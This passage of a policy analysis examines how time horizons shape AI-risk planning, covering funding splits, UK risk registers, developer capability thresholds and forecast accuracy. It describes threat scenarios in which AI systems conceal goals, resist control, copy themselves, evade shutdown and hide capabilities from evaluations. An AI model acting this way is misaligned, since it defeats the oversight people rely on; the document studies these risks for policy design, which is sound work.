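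For work that prevents AI takeover, leverage depends on how much the work lowers the risk and on how good the future would be if takeover were avoided. A world that avoids takeover can still go badly, for instance through a coup or a great war. Taylor estimates that a future without takeover would be worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and MacAskill estimates 54% more. They rate the 2045 scenario well below the 2035 one, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

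Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 2027 or 2035, and a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if it arrives in 2035. She should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if she could cut the risk in that scenario by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this threshold. Funders are less likely to meet it, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years.

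Funders who wait may also have more to spend. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources two to six times. But governments and other donors would also have more time to act, so each extra dollar might achieve less.

MacAskill and Taylor favour focusing on arrival dates ten or more years away for work that improves the future only if people keep control, such as preventing coups. They think an AI takeover, which would waste such work, is less likely if AI arrives late. The same belief could partly explain why the summit respondents who expected later AGI wanted fewer resources for misaligned AI, though the survey didn't ask for their reasons.

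MacAskill and Taylor call many of their inputs guesses and say they might have favoured the 2027 scenario on a different day, so their method is more useful than their numbers. Anyone who prioritises early-arrival scenarios only because the risk of takeover is higher in them has left out how much preventing takeover would be worth.

### An example of dividing a budget

Suppose the analyst advises a funder with $100 million to spend. She gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 40% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2040, a 30% chance of arriving later and a 5% chance of never arriving. The funder can pay for fast work, such as testing and securing current systems, or slow work, such as training researchers and building institutions.

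The third and fourth columns give her estimates of how many percentage points catastrophe risk would fall if the whole budget went to one kind of work. The last two columns show these estimates multiplied by the chance of each arrival period.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Fast work | Slow work | Chance × fast | Chance × slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
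| 2031 to 2040 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| After 2040 | 30% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Never | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.44 | 0.525 |

Slow work does slightly better overall, but it is better to split the money than to give it all to slow work, because the first projects funded are usually the best ones. Suppose that quadrupling the money for either kind of work only doubles its effect. The best split is then proportional to the squares of the two totals, 0.44² for fast work and 0.525² for slow work. That gives 41% to fast work and 59% to slow work, and removes almost 0.7 points of risk.

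If the analyst stops at 2030, she counts only the first row. Fast work keeps more than half of its value, but slow work loses 95% and now looks ten times worse than fast work.

| Arrivals counted | Share for fast work | Share for slow work | Risk actually removed, compared with the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 99% | 1% | 72% |
| By 2040 | 59% | 41% | 98% |
| All | 41% | 59% | 100% |

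Ending the analysis at 2030 gives up more than a quarter of the benefit, but ending it at 2040 gives up only about 2%. In this example, the analysis needs to run long enough for slow work to start producing results, and extending it further adds little. That would change if slow work helped mainly with arrivals after 2040.

The end date can affect the size of the budget too. If AGI arrives by 2030 and causes a catastrophe, the analyst sees only a 60% chance that the catastrophe will also happen by 2030. If she counts only catastrophes that happen by then, the best plan seems to remove about 0.11 points of risk instead of almost 0.7, even before discounting. The funder might then decide that the work isn't worth $100 million.

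The best share for fast work depends heavily on her probabilities and less on differences in the value of the future. If she doubles the chance of AGI by 2030 to 50%, and gives 25% to the 2030s and 20% to later years, the share rises from 41% to 74%. Applying Taylor's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045 to her three original periods changes it only to 42%, and using MacAskill's changes it to 36%.

These shares apply to all the money spent on the problem, so a funder also needs to know what others are paying for. Suppose other donors already spend $1 billion, 70% of it on fast work, and the same shares are best for the larger total. Slow work should then get about $650 million of the combined $1.1 billion, but it has only $300 million. The new funder should give the entire $100 million to slow work, even though the analyst thinks AGI could well arrive by 2030.

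## Writing the horizon into risk registers, laws and safety frameworks

A poor time horizon is harder to correct in an official document than in a grant program, where the funder can change the end date in the next round. This is because the official horizon also determines who has to prepare for a danger. If a danger falls outside the horizon of every official document, preparing for it may be nobody's job. Britain has published enough about its methods to show how this can happen.

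### Two years or five

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes, and estimate how likely it is. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the estimate covers two years for malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, and five years for all others, such as floods and accidents. Malicious risks get the shorter period because they can change much more quickly.

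Both periods are rolling windows. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, makes clear that each likelihood is a cumulative probability, but it doesn't give the period's start date. The 2023 register drew on an assessment completed in 2022, so part of a two-year window may have passed before the public saw the register.

Officials score both kinds of risk on one scale. A score of 1 means a likelihood below 0.2%, and scores of 2 to 5 begin at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. The Cabinet Office's stated aim is to let readers compare risks like for like, but officials assess the two kinds over different periods, which makes their scores harder to compare. The table shows, for four malicious risks, how an accident with the same constant yearly rate would score.

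| Chance of an attack within two years | Score | Chance of an equally frequent accident within five years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 1.2% | 3 |
| 1.5% | 3 | 3.7% | 3 |
| 3% | 3 | 7.3% | 4 |
| 15% | 4 | 33% | 5 |

In three of the four cases the attack looks less likely than the accident only because officials looked less far ahead.

AI risks could fall under either period. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers is a malicious risk, so the two-year period applies. An AI agent that damages the same computers while carrying out an innocent instruction is presumably an accident, so the five-year period would apply. It is unclear which period would cover a system that pursues harmful goals of its own, since its behaviour is hostile but there is no human attacker. If the periods start at publication, the choice would decide whether officials look as far as July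 2028 or July 2031.

### AI as a chronic risk

Officials have not had to make that choice, because they class AI as a *chronic risk*. The guide to the 2026 register defines chronic risks as continuous, long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, and groups AI with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Officials estimate a likelihood over two or five years only for acute risks, which are separate events that need an emergency response.

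The division between chronic and acute risks depends more on the kind of response than on timing. According to the Cabinet Office's methodology, chronic risks usually, but not always, develop over a longer time, and governments tend to respond to them by changing policy rather than taking emergency measures. Calling AI a chronic risk is therefore not a forecast that its harms are distant, though readers could easily take it as one.

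The 2020 register also covered chronic risks. Officials dropped them from the classified assessment in 2022 and from the public register in 2023. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* replaced this coverage in July 2025. It covers 26 risks, including the use and capabilities of AI, and describes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments" as less effective for chronic risks because these risks are systemic and enduring. Its method combines published evidence with scenarios, workshops about the future, and maps of how one risk could worsen another.

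The document also includes an exercise for organisations, in which participants pick several chronic risks, write a short story about how these might combine, and work out the consequences 2–3, 3–5 and 5–20 years ahead. In the worked example, AI-designed ransomware spreads while firms cannot find enough people to defend their systems. The exercise looks much further ahead than the register does, but participants don't have to estimate how likely the events or consequences are.

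That is a sensible choice for some of AI's effects. AI already affects jobs, so asking for the probability that it will do so within five years would mean little. What matters is how large the effect is and who feels it. But an AI system that escapes its operators' control and shuts down a power grid is a discrete event, and officials could ask how likely it is by a given date, just as they do for a cyber attack on the same grid.

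The government has a partial safeguard against this problem. At every update of the register, the departments responsible for acute risks must show how AI and other chronic risks affect those risks. The guide gives the example of AI making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The safeguard works when AI worsens a danger that a department is already responsible for, but less well when AI creates a new kind of emergency, because the register has no existing entry to update.

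In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next national risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) replied that such scenarios are in a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He did not commit to adding them to the national register, and he did not mention what period the department's register covers.

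The July edition seems not to have changed this. Its guide still lists AI as a chronic risk. The new acute risks it describes include failures of digital systems and disruption to data infrastructure, but not an AI system acting outside human control. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published the same day, puts AI under "longer term challenges" and discusses jobs, social trust and deepfakes.

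### The government's own scenarios for 2030

A month earlier, other officials had described a much more alarming possibility on a much shorter timescale. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science wrote with the AI Security Institute and the same science department, sets out five possible futures to help officials test policies. In one, Take-Off, the leading AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards. During training they have picked up concealed goals to resist control and gain influence, without their developers noticing. Governments and companies in an arms race dismiss the warning signs and give the systems significant control over critical infrastructure.

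Loss of control also appears in a future where AI progress slows. In Open Frontier, operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources, copy themselves in large numbers and evade shutdown. So the danger doesn't depend entirely on AI reaching superhuman ability by 2030.

The Government Office for Science stresses that the scenarios are not predictions, and it did not estimate how likely each one is. The scenarios leave out anything the British government might do in response, so that departments can test their own ideas against them. The office also hopes departments will use them as a shared baseline. The scenarios show that the government's scientific advisers find it plausible enough to plan for that AI will escape control by 2030, but they are not evidence that it probably will.

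That fits poorly with the register, which is also meant for plausible worst cases. A risk doesn't have to be likely to be included, since the lowest likelihood score covers anything under 0.2%. Officials could reasonably leave out Take-Off if they judged it a highly unlikely extreme, but they would need some estimate of its probability, and neither the scenarios nor the chronic-risk method provides one.

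| Document | How far ahead it looks | AI outside human control |
|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register, malicious risks | Two years, to about July 2028 | No entry among the additions its guide describes |
| National Risk Register, other risks | Five years, to about July 2031 | No entry among the additions its guide describes |
| Chronic Risks Analysis | No single end date; its exercise runs to 20 years and beyond | AI is one of 26 risks, under a method that favours scenarios over probabilities |
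| Science department's AI risk register | Not stated in the minister's answer | Included |
| AI Scenarios 2030 | To 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 | In two of the five scenarios, with no likelihoods |

A two-year assessment would end before the systems in Take-Off appear. A five-year assessment would cover about their first two and a half years.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), an earlier set, also ended in 2030. Officials developed it quickly in 2023 for that year's AI Safety Summit and published it in April 2025. The end of 2030 was about seven years away when they began and about four and a half years away when the current scenarios came out. The stated reason for looking at outcomes in 2030 is that detailed claims about particular AI models would soon be out of date. That is a good reason to describe outcomes instead of models, but not a reason to choose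 2030 over another year, such as 2033.

Keeping the date lets departments see how official expectations for the same year have changed. The scenarios' scores complicate this comparison, because the Government Office for Science asks readers to interpret the 1-to-5 ratings relative to the present and to the time horizon. The slowest plausible future has a capability score of 1 in both sets, but its AI is far more capable in the new one. In the first set, a 1 meant that AI had improved "somewhat since the early 2020s", whereas it now means that AI writes nearly all code.

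The 2030 end date also leaves the worst outcomes to short outlooks to 2040. In Take-Off, AI systems control critical infrastructure by 2030, but no catastrophe has happened yet. The possibility that they go on to threaten humanity's existence appears in the outlook. Augmented Growth, the most reassuring scenario, gets the top score for security in 2030, but in its outlook dangerous systems could still spread because enforcing safety measures worldwide remains hard. In a third scenario, the complete automation of AI research may come only after 2030. Testing a policy only against the state of the world in 2030 would miss all three possibilities. The outlooks are brief because the Government Office for Science expects outcomes to become much more uncertain by 2040.

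### When a chronic risk needs an emergency response

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents went beyond what their operators intended in several incidents. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, mentions cases reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. In October, Narayan announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. It was also considering stronger protection against loss of control, including ways to report near misses, in the rules that will accompany a cyber security bill then before the House of Lords.

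The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. This fits the register's definition of an acute risk. It is therefore sensible to place AI in both categories, as the 2023 methodology suggested when it described AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute risks". Officials could leave its effects on jobs and trust in the Chronic Risks Analysis and give loss of control its own entry in the register, with a stated time period.

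The main difficulty with such an entry is that officials would have little evidence on which to base a likelihood. They already put the likelihood of "disease X", a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, at 5–25% over five years, but they can draw on the record of past pandemics. The record of AI agents exceeding their instructions is short and includes nothing on a national scale. An honest estimate would be a wide range with low confidence, but it would give officials something to revise.

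AI entries in risk registers would also need more than one scenario. Before Covid-19, Britain's worst-case pandemic scenario assumed influenza. Planners have since widened it to cover all five routes by which diseases spread. An AI entry that described only a superhuman system with hidden goals could leave the country unprepared for thousands of ordinary AI agents failing at once.

Waiting for the next Chronic Risks Analysis would be a poor alternative. Ministers have promised one before the end of this Parliament, which can last until July 2029, and the systems described in Take-Off might already exist by then.

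### Thirty years in an American law

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 uses a much longer horizon. It requires a report to Congress that includes experts' estimates of the cumulative risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten. The research organisation RAND carried out the first assessment, published as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). It covers AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and concludes that the overall risk has been growing and will probably keep growing in the coming decade.

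Asking for both periods is sensible, because the ten-year forecast shows whether the danger may come early or late in the thirty years. The Act's weak point is its schedule, which requires a new report only every ten years, so the next one is not due until the 2030s. That may be often enough for supervolcanoes, but the AI safety leaders who answered the February 2026 survey gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, so on their view it could easily arrive between one report and the next.

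The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is published far more often but has a shorter horizon. Its discussion of future capabilities runs to 2030 and includes scenarios in which progress slows, continues or speeds up. It reviews the evidence for each kind of risk but doesn't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by that date, so a government that wants an estimate has to find one elsewhere or produce its own.

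### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

AI companies mostly tie their safety plans to conditions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) both rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm without stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes between a model that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons and one that could help them make new ones. DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests to detect models approaching them.

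A threshold works whether a model reaches it in 2027 or 2040, but the company still has to decide how often to check. DeepMind and Anthropic have both used the calendar to limit how long they can go between checks. DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning it. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy similarly combined a fourfold increase with a six-month limit. The third version adds risk reports every three to six months.

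Expected dates also affect what companies work on. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that they are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible that it will be by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, with measures that developers could put in place quickly if needed, and they focus on those that fit how companies already train AI. These measures will still be useful if AGI comes after 2030, but a company that did nothing else would neglect research that takes ten years to produce results.

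The obvious objection to thresholds is that a model might jump past one between tests, and recent progress makes this a practical concern. Narayan's September statement cites AI Security Institute tests in which the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well above that trend.

Shah and colleagues reply that progress is roughly continuous. They don't expect large leaps in ability without large increases in computing power or research effort, so dangerous abilities should show up first in weaker forms. But they recognise that if AI speeds up AI research, a lot of continuous progress could fit into a few months.

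A developer can allow for this by setting an alarm well below the dangerous level. How far below depends on how much abilities could grow before the next test and then while safeguards are being installed. If these two periods total *L* months and abilities double every *D* months, abilities grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) before the safeguards are ready. The table measures ability by the length of task a model can complete.

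| Time between tests | Time to install safeguards | Growth if ability doubles every 5 months | Growth if it doubles every 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 6 months | 4 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 times | 147 times |

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete cyber tasks that take an expert 80 hours. A company on the middle schedule should raise the alarm at 20 hours if the five-month trend holds, but at five hours if progress becomes twice as fast. Shortening the delays helps far more than refining the threshold, which is also the best argument for measures developers can apply at short notice.

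A buffer doesn't help if a model hides what it can do. In the Take-Off scenario, the leading system conceals its goals so well that incidents look isolated and repairs appear to work. *AI Scenarios 2030* predicts that evaluation in general will become harder as systems improve. A framework that relies on tests should therefore also set a date, or a level of computing power, at which stronger safeguards apply unless the developer can show that they aren't needed. This would sometimes require safeguards that bring no benefit, but the burden of resolving a doubtful test result would fall on the developer that wants to proceed.

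Britain has no legal AI risk thresholds for companies. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's approach. It also criticises weak controls on how companies train and use models internally before release. A company that checks a threshold only when it launches a product would miss whatever the model does inside the company beforehand.

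### Calendars and triggers in law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, combines a condition with a date. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models define tiers of risk, based at least partly on capabilities, and then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution and draw on other people's forecasts, but they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

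Company forecasts of when their models will reach a capability tier give regulators advance notice that a threshold alone would not. But companies define many of the tiers themselves, so one company's "tier 3 by 2028" may not mean the same as another's. Each company also forecasts only its own models, and the first dangerous system may come from someone else. Finally, the forecasts estimate when a capability will arrive, not how likely harm is afterwards.

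California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, combine scheduled duties with duties triggered by events. The main duties for large developers are listed below.

| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Review the company's safety framework | Calendar: at least once a year | Calendar: once a year |
| Summarise, for state officials, any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Calendar: every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | |
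| Publish a report on a new frontier model | Trigger: before or at deployment | |
| Publish and justify a material change to the framework | Trigger: within 30 days of the change | |
| Report a critical safety incident | Trigger: within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Trigger: within 72 hours |

The blank cells mark duties left out of this comparison, and don't mean that New York has no similar rule.

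Scheduled reviews and event triggers compensate for each other's weaknesses. If the AI Security Institute's trend continued, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about fivefold between annual reviews, so a yearly review alone would be too slow. Triggers respond to change, but only if the company notices the event. Incident reports start only after something has gone wrong, which is too late for an irreversible catastrophe. California's three-monthly summaries are valuable because they don't depend on a launch or an accident.

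Neither law specifies how far ahead companies must look. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, but it doesn't set a period for assessing that risk. One company could assess the six months until it replaces the model, while another assesses the whole period in which copies might still be in use. Both could comply, but their conclusions would not be comparable. This gap matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the copies. Adding a phrase such as "over the period in which the model is likely to remain in use" would narrow it.

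### A checklist for drafting or reviewing a horizon clause

The examples below imagine an entry for loss of control in Britain's National Risk Register.

1. **Name the event and how bad it has to be.** "Risks from AI" could mean lost jobs or human extinction. The entry might cover an AI system that acts outside its operators' instructions and causes an emergency needing a national response. Smaller incidents and near misses belong in a separate count, since they are the likeliest source of evidence.
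2. **Write out the start and end dates.** "At least once between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031" leaves less room for argument than "within five years". If the window rolls forward, each edition should print the new dates.
3. **Check that the category doesn't choose the horizon by accident.** If similar harms get two years or five depending on whether anyone intended them, show both figures. A label such as "chronic" should never be the only reason for having no figure at all.
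4. **Give a second, later horizon.** One extra line for 2040 is enough. It can be a range, or a description if officials have no basis for a number.
5. **State what the estimate assumes about policy.** The scenarios for 2030 leave out any government response, while a register might count existing safeguards. Readers who compare the two need to know this.
6. **Define any threshold so that an outsider could tell when a system has crossed it.** Name the test, who runs it and who decides in a doubtful case. Say whether the threshold applies during training and internal use or only at release.
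7. **Compare the warning time with the time needed to act.** If a safeguard takes ten months to install, an alarm that gives six months' notice is too late. The remedy is an earlier alarm or a faster safeguard.
8. **Pair every trigger with a date, and every date with a trigger.** The entry might fall due for review each July, and also within 30 days of a serious incident or of a model passing a named test. The fixed review catches events that nobody reported.
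9. **Trace the danger through the other documents.** When one register leaves a risk to another, look up whether the other covers the same event over the same years, and which official is responsible for it. For AI outside human control in Britain, the public documents do not yet answer that.

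## Revising the horizon as dates pass

An estimate with a fixed end date goes stale even if its author learns nothing new, because every quiet year leaves less time for the event to happen. Suppose a forecaster put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% for the ten years to the end of 2030. If the hazard rate is constant and no catastrophe occurs, the risk with *n* years left is:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(*n*/10)

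At the start of 2027, with four years left, this comes to 1 − 0.9^0.4, or about 4%.

| At the start of | Years left | Remaining risk at a constant hazard rate | Yearly risk implied by still saying 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 6 | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| 2027 | 4 | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| 2029 | 2 | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 2030 | 1 | 1.0% | 10% |

If a forecaster put the risk by 2031 at 10% in 2021 and still says 10% in 2027, her forecast now implies two and a half times the yearly risk, because four years remain instead of ten. Either she has become more worried or she has not updated her forecast. A rolling forecast of "10% within the next ten years" stays at 10% if the yearly risk is constant, because its end date moves forward each year.

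The adjustment matters much less for distant dates. The AI safety leaders' February 2026 median of 25% by 2100 would fall only to 23.5% after five years without the event.

Years without a catastrophe may also be weak evidence that the yearly risk was lower than the forecaster thought. If she began by considering a yearly risk of 1% and one of 5% equally likely, six years without a catastrophe would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

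### When AGI is late

For a transition risk, the constant-rate adjustment can remove danger that has only been delayed. The imagined analyst puts the risk at 3% by the end of 2030, 17% by 2100 and 19% ever. If 2030 ends without a catastrophe, her new estimates should depend on whether AGI has arrived.

| At the end of 2030 | Risk by 2100 | Risk ever |
|---|---|---|
| Her original estimates | 17% | 19% |
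| AGI has not arrived | 16% | 18.7% |
| AGI has arrived, with no catastrophe so far | 9% | 9% |

In the second row, the risk falls only because the probability she gives to AGI never arriving rises from 5% to about 7%. Nearly all of the danger still lies ahead. In the third row, humanity has survived the period in which she expected 60% of the catastrophes from early AGI, so her estimate falls by more than half. (This assumes that any catastrophe from AGI built by 2030 would come before 2100.) Someone who knows only that no catastrophe has happened can't tell these two situations apart.

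### How far long forecasts have moved

AI Impacts' surveys show that the expected date of human-level AI can stay nearly the same for years and then change sharply. Grace and colleagues report that the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of being feasible moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date for automating all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

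Forecasts for narrower tasks barely moved. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. The researchers may have decided that human-level AI would follow these tasks sooner than they had expected. Or, after a year that included ChatGPT and GPT-4, they may have felt more optimistic about progress in general, which could easily change their forecast for something decades away. An official who had set a planning horizon by the 2022 median would have had to move it by 13 years, even though the forecasts that anyone could check soon had changed little.

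One of the narrower forecasts has since failed badly. In 2023 the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. (The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven such problems in 2000.) Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median in a further survey in December 2024 was about 2054, so researchers were not expecting this ability any sooner.

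AI solved two of the problems in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that some 10,000 AI agents had settled the question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement that he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

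These results fit the survey's wording well. Grace and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours and several million dollars to find the Navier–Stokes proof. The agents and their human directors relied on a strategy that two Spanish mathematicians had developed, but a human team would have relied on it too. The Riemann proof fits slightly less well because Alpöge worked on it alongside the AI. By either result, the milestone came about three years after the survey instead of 27.

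A forecast that gives an event a 50% chance by a certain date also allows for it to happen much earlier. At a constant hazard rate, a 50% chance within 27 years implies about a 7% chance within three. One surprise of that size could be bad luck, so it is worth checking whether AI forecasts have generally predicted progress that was too slow.

### How accurate the short forecasts were

The XPT is a broader test because its organisers chose the questions in 2022, before anyone knew which would produce surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the eventual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

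| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that continued the existing trend.

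The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI and also gave higher estimates of AI risk, but their better record is only weak evidence for those risk estimates. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' higher probabilities would favour their view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, and counted as a single observation, they favour the experts by a factor of only about two to four. The outcomes also concern how capable AI becomes rather than how dangerous it is.

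Accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions was not associated with any particular view of long-term risk. More questions resolve in 2030, which will allow a test over eight years instead of three.

### What the LEAP panel changed its mind about

In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times.

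| Group | Average level expected, 2025 | Average level expected, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, mainly because the superforecasters changed their answers. Most individuals changed little. 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. These rises and falls partly cancel out in the averages. Because 2040 was nine months closer the second time, even an unchanged answer would imply slightly faster change.

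In the spring survey, panelists forecast METR's task-completion time horizon for the end of 2026, meaning the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% reliability. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and came close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

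The panel's longer forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Together with 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, this implies the horizon would take at least 29 months to double. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. At that pace, the May record would have grown to eight hours by about the end of October 2026. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but their forecast implied a very sharp one.

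### When the measure changes too

Time horizons are hard to use for scoring forecasts because METR keeps having to change how it measures them. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, and re-estimated earlier models' horizons. In March, METR reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons at 50% reliability by up to 20%. The correction had less effect on older models, so it changed the trend as well as the latest figures.

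*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, suggests that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. Allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those task times, as large as the differences between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value of a three-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.9 hours, a much wider range than the one separating LEAP's three groups.

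*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds in the rest of its title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who was right about coding tasks could still be wrong about when AI will be able to direct research, and the ability to direct research may matter more for the arrival of AGI.

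### What a short forecast says about a long one

A missed forecast about capabilities is good evidence about when AGI will arrive, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous it will be. In the arrival model, expecting AGI sooner mostly moves the danger earlier and adds little to the total risk. This fits the finding that even the best questions about 2030 barely narrowed the disagreement between sceptics and concerned forecasters.

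Forecasts of economic effects have held up better than those of capabilities. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so underestimating AI's capabilities evidently doesn't mean underestimating its economic effects.

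A period without a catastrophe is strong evidence only against forecasts that made one fairly likely. If no catastrophe occurs by the end of 2030, someone who had said 3% loses almost no credibility compared with someone who had said 0.1%, since both thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Christiano's 50% estimate is easier to test. If development continues at full speed until November 2029 without an AI takeover, the odds in favour of his estimate over one of 1% should halve.

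The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in 2026, and its experience shows how hard it is to extrapolate from short-run results. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*. At that pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than during 2027. By July, more data had raised the figure to about 75%. Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, this modest change moves the period four to six months earlier, to roughly August 2027 to December 2028.

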